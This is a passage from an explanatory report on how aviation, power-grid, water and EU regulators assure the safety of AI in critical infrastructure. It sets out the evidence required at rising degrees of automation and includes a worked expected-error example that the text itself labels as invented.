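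Aviation has more detailed plans for AI. An aircraft's systems must meet the same failure limits whatever technology they use, including the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. Developers usually show that software is acceptable by following the industry standard DO-178C, which requires them to trace each requirement to the code and the code back to a requirement. A neural network contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement this way.

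EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, proposed a substitute called learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and shows how well the model performs on data it hasn't seen. EASA also grades AI by its authority, from assistance (Level 1) through human-AI teaming (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3). The paper covers only the first two. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work.

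The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) require the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. For machinery, the Commission must add AI requirements to the existing machinery law, so manufacturers won't have to follow two sets of rules.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk applications and use that experience to move to more critical ones. This would produce the operating record that AI lacks, but AI could take many years to reach flight controls.

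NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for companies that run North America's high-voltage grid. They mostly specify results and procedures, which apply whatever software a company uses. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and staff certain control-room positions with certified people. A company could use AI to advise those people but could hardly use it to replace them. Companies must also test many software changes to their most important computer systems before installing them, which would affect frequent AI updates.

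NERC's standards mostly don't cover local distribution networks, where state regulators have more authority. New York's order to list every use of AI is binding and applies to these networks, but it doesn't require proof that any system is reliable.

| Area | Binding rules | Advice or proposals on AI | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU water, energy and traffic | AI Act, from December 2027 | Technical standards, mostly unfinished | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight and a stated accuracy |
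| Nuclear power | Plant licences and safety rules | Joint 2024 paper | The plant stays safe if the AI fails; in Britain, a safety case |
| Aviation | Certification rules and failure limits | EASA's proposed specifications, FAA roadmap | Failure analysis, plus data and test results for the model's operating conditions |
| North American grid | NERC standards | CISA guidance | Compliance with operating, staffing and security rules; no failure rate for the AI |
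| OT in general | Each sector's safety law | CISA guidance, NIST's planned profile | Staged tests, logs and a working fallback |

### Are the rules too weak or too strict?

Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI is spreading through US infrastructure faster than the safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. In their view, utilities should build in resilience now, because making changes will cost far more once they depend on AI.

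Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that companies are adopting industrial AI faster than they are improving their monitoring of the systems it affects. Dragos sells such monitoring, so Lee has an interest in the conclusion, but a utility that can't see what its AI is doing will struggle to collect evidence for a safety case.

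The comparison with the internet is a good reason to act early, but fast adoption isn't necessarily dangerous. Most of the uses New York's regulators already knew about were advisory. The case for strict rules is much stronger when AI controls equipment, because a wrong command to a circuit breaker does far more harm than a mistaken forecast about tree branches.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic because they give companies more time without fixing the underlying requirements.

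Delaying the use of AI can also make infrastructure less safe. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for a federal inquiry into AI and the grid, focus on how AI could support reliability as the grid changes rapidly. Stewart and colleagues rated the harm of not using AI to find faults on power lines as high. A long approval process could also leave a plant with an outdated model when a more reliable one is available.

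How much caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a hidden flaw could be. Suppose 1,000 waterworks each average one dangerous dosing error every 20 years, or 50 a year in total. A new AI would probably halve this, but there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that causes one dangerous error a year at each of them. The table shows the expected errors in the first year.

| Policy | If the AI works well | If it has the flaw | Average, with a 10% chance of the flaw |
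|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use it | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Try it at 20 works | 49.5 | 69 | 51.5 |
| Use it everywhere | 25 | 1,000 | 122.5 |

The trial is clearly better than using the AI everywhere. If the AI works well, limiting it to a trial for a year leads to about 25 avoidable errors, but if it has the flaw, the trial prevents more than 900.

If the flaw caused only one error per works every ten years, using the AI everywhere would lead to an average of 32.5 errors, fewer than the 50 without it. In a trial at 20 works, the flaw would cause only about two errors a year, too few to identify it with confidence. Strict testing would therefore delay a useful tool and provide little information.

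These invented numbers suggest that critics are more likely to be right about tools whose worst failures are mild, while Pendleton and colleagues are more likely to be right about AI that could fail badly at many sites at once. Rules that become stricter as AI gets more authority would address much of both concerns. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also argue for limited autonomy, because AI built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises.

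### What an applicant would have to show

The table below combines the guidance and standards with the evidence on testing, operators and safeguards. No regulator uses it as a checklist. Each row adds to the requirements in the rows above it.

| Degree of automation | What the applicant would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises, and an operator makes every change | Accuracy on this plant's own data, including rare conditions; independent readings with which operators can check the advice; normal operation without the AI | Too few records of emergencies |
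| The AI prepares commands, and an operator approves each one | How many planted errors operators catch; enough time to check each command; a way to stop the AI; logs that separate its actions from theirs | Operators may check less carefully as the AI improves |
| The AI acts alone within limits, with separate protection | A dangerous failure rate low enough for the protection around it; how often it makes the trip act; a verified monitor; a tested fallback; new evidence after each update | A single site may need decades of operation; for an LLM, ISO/IEC list no adequate method unless it can't affect the safety functions |
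| The AI performs the safety function itself | The failure rate and development evidence for the required SIL, without relying on another system to catch its errors | Extra methods may be enough for a small, fixed model, but ISO/IEC list none that would be enough for an LLM |
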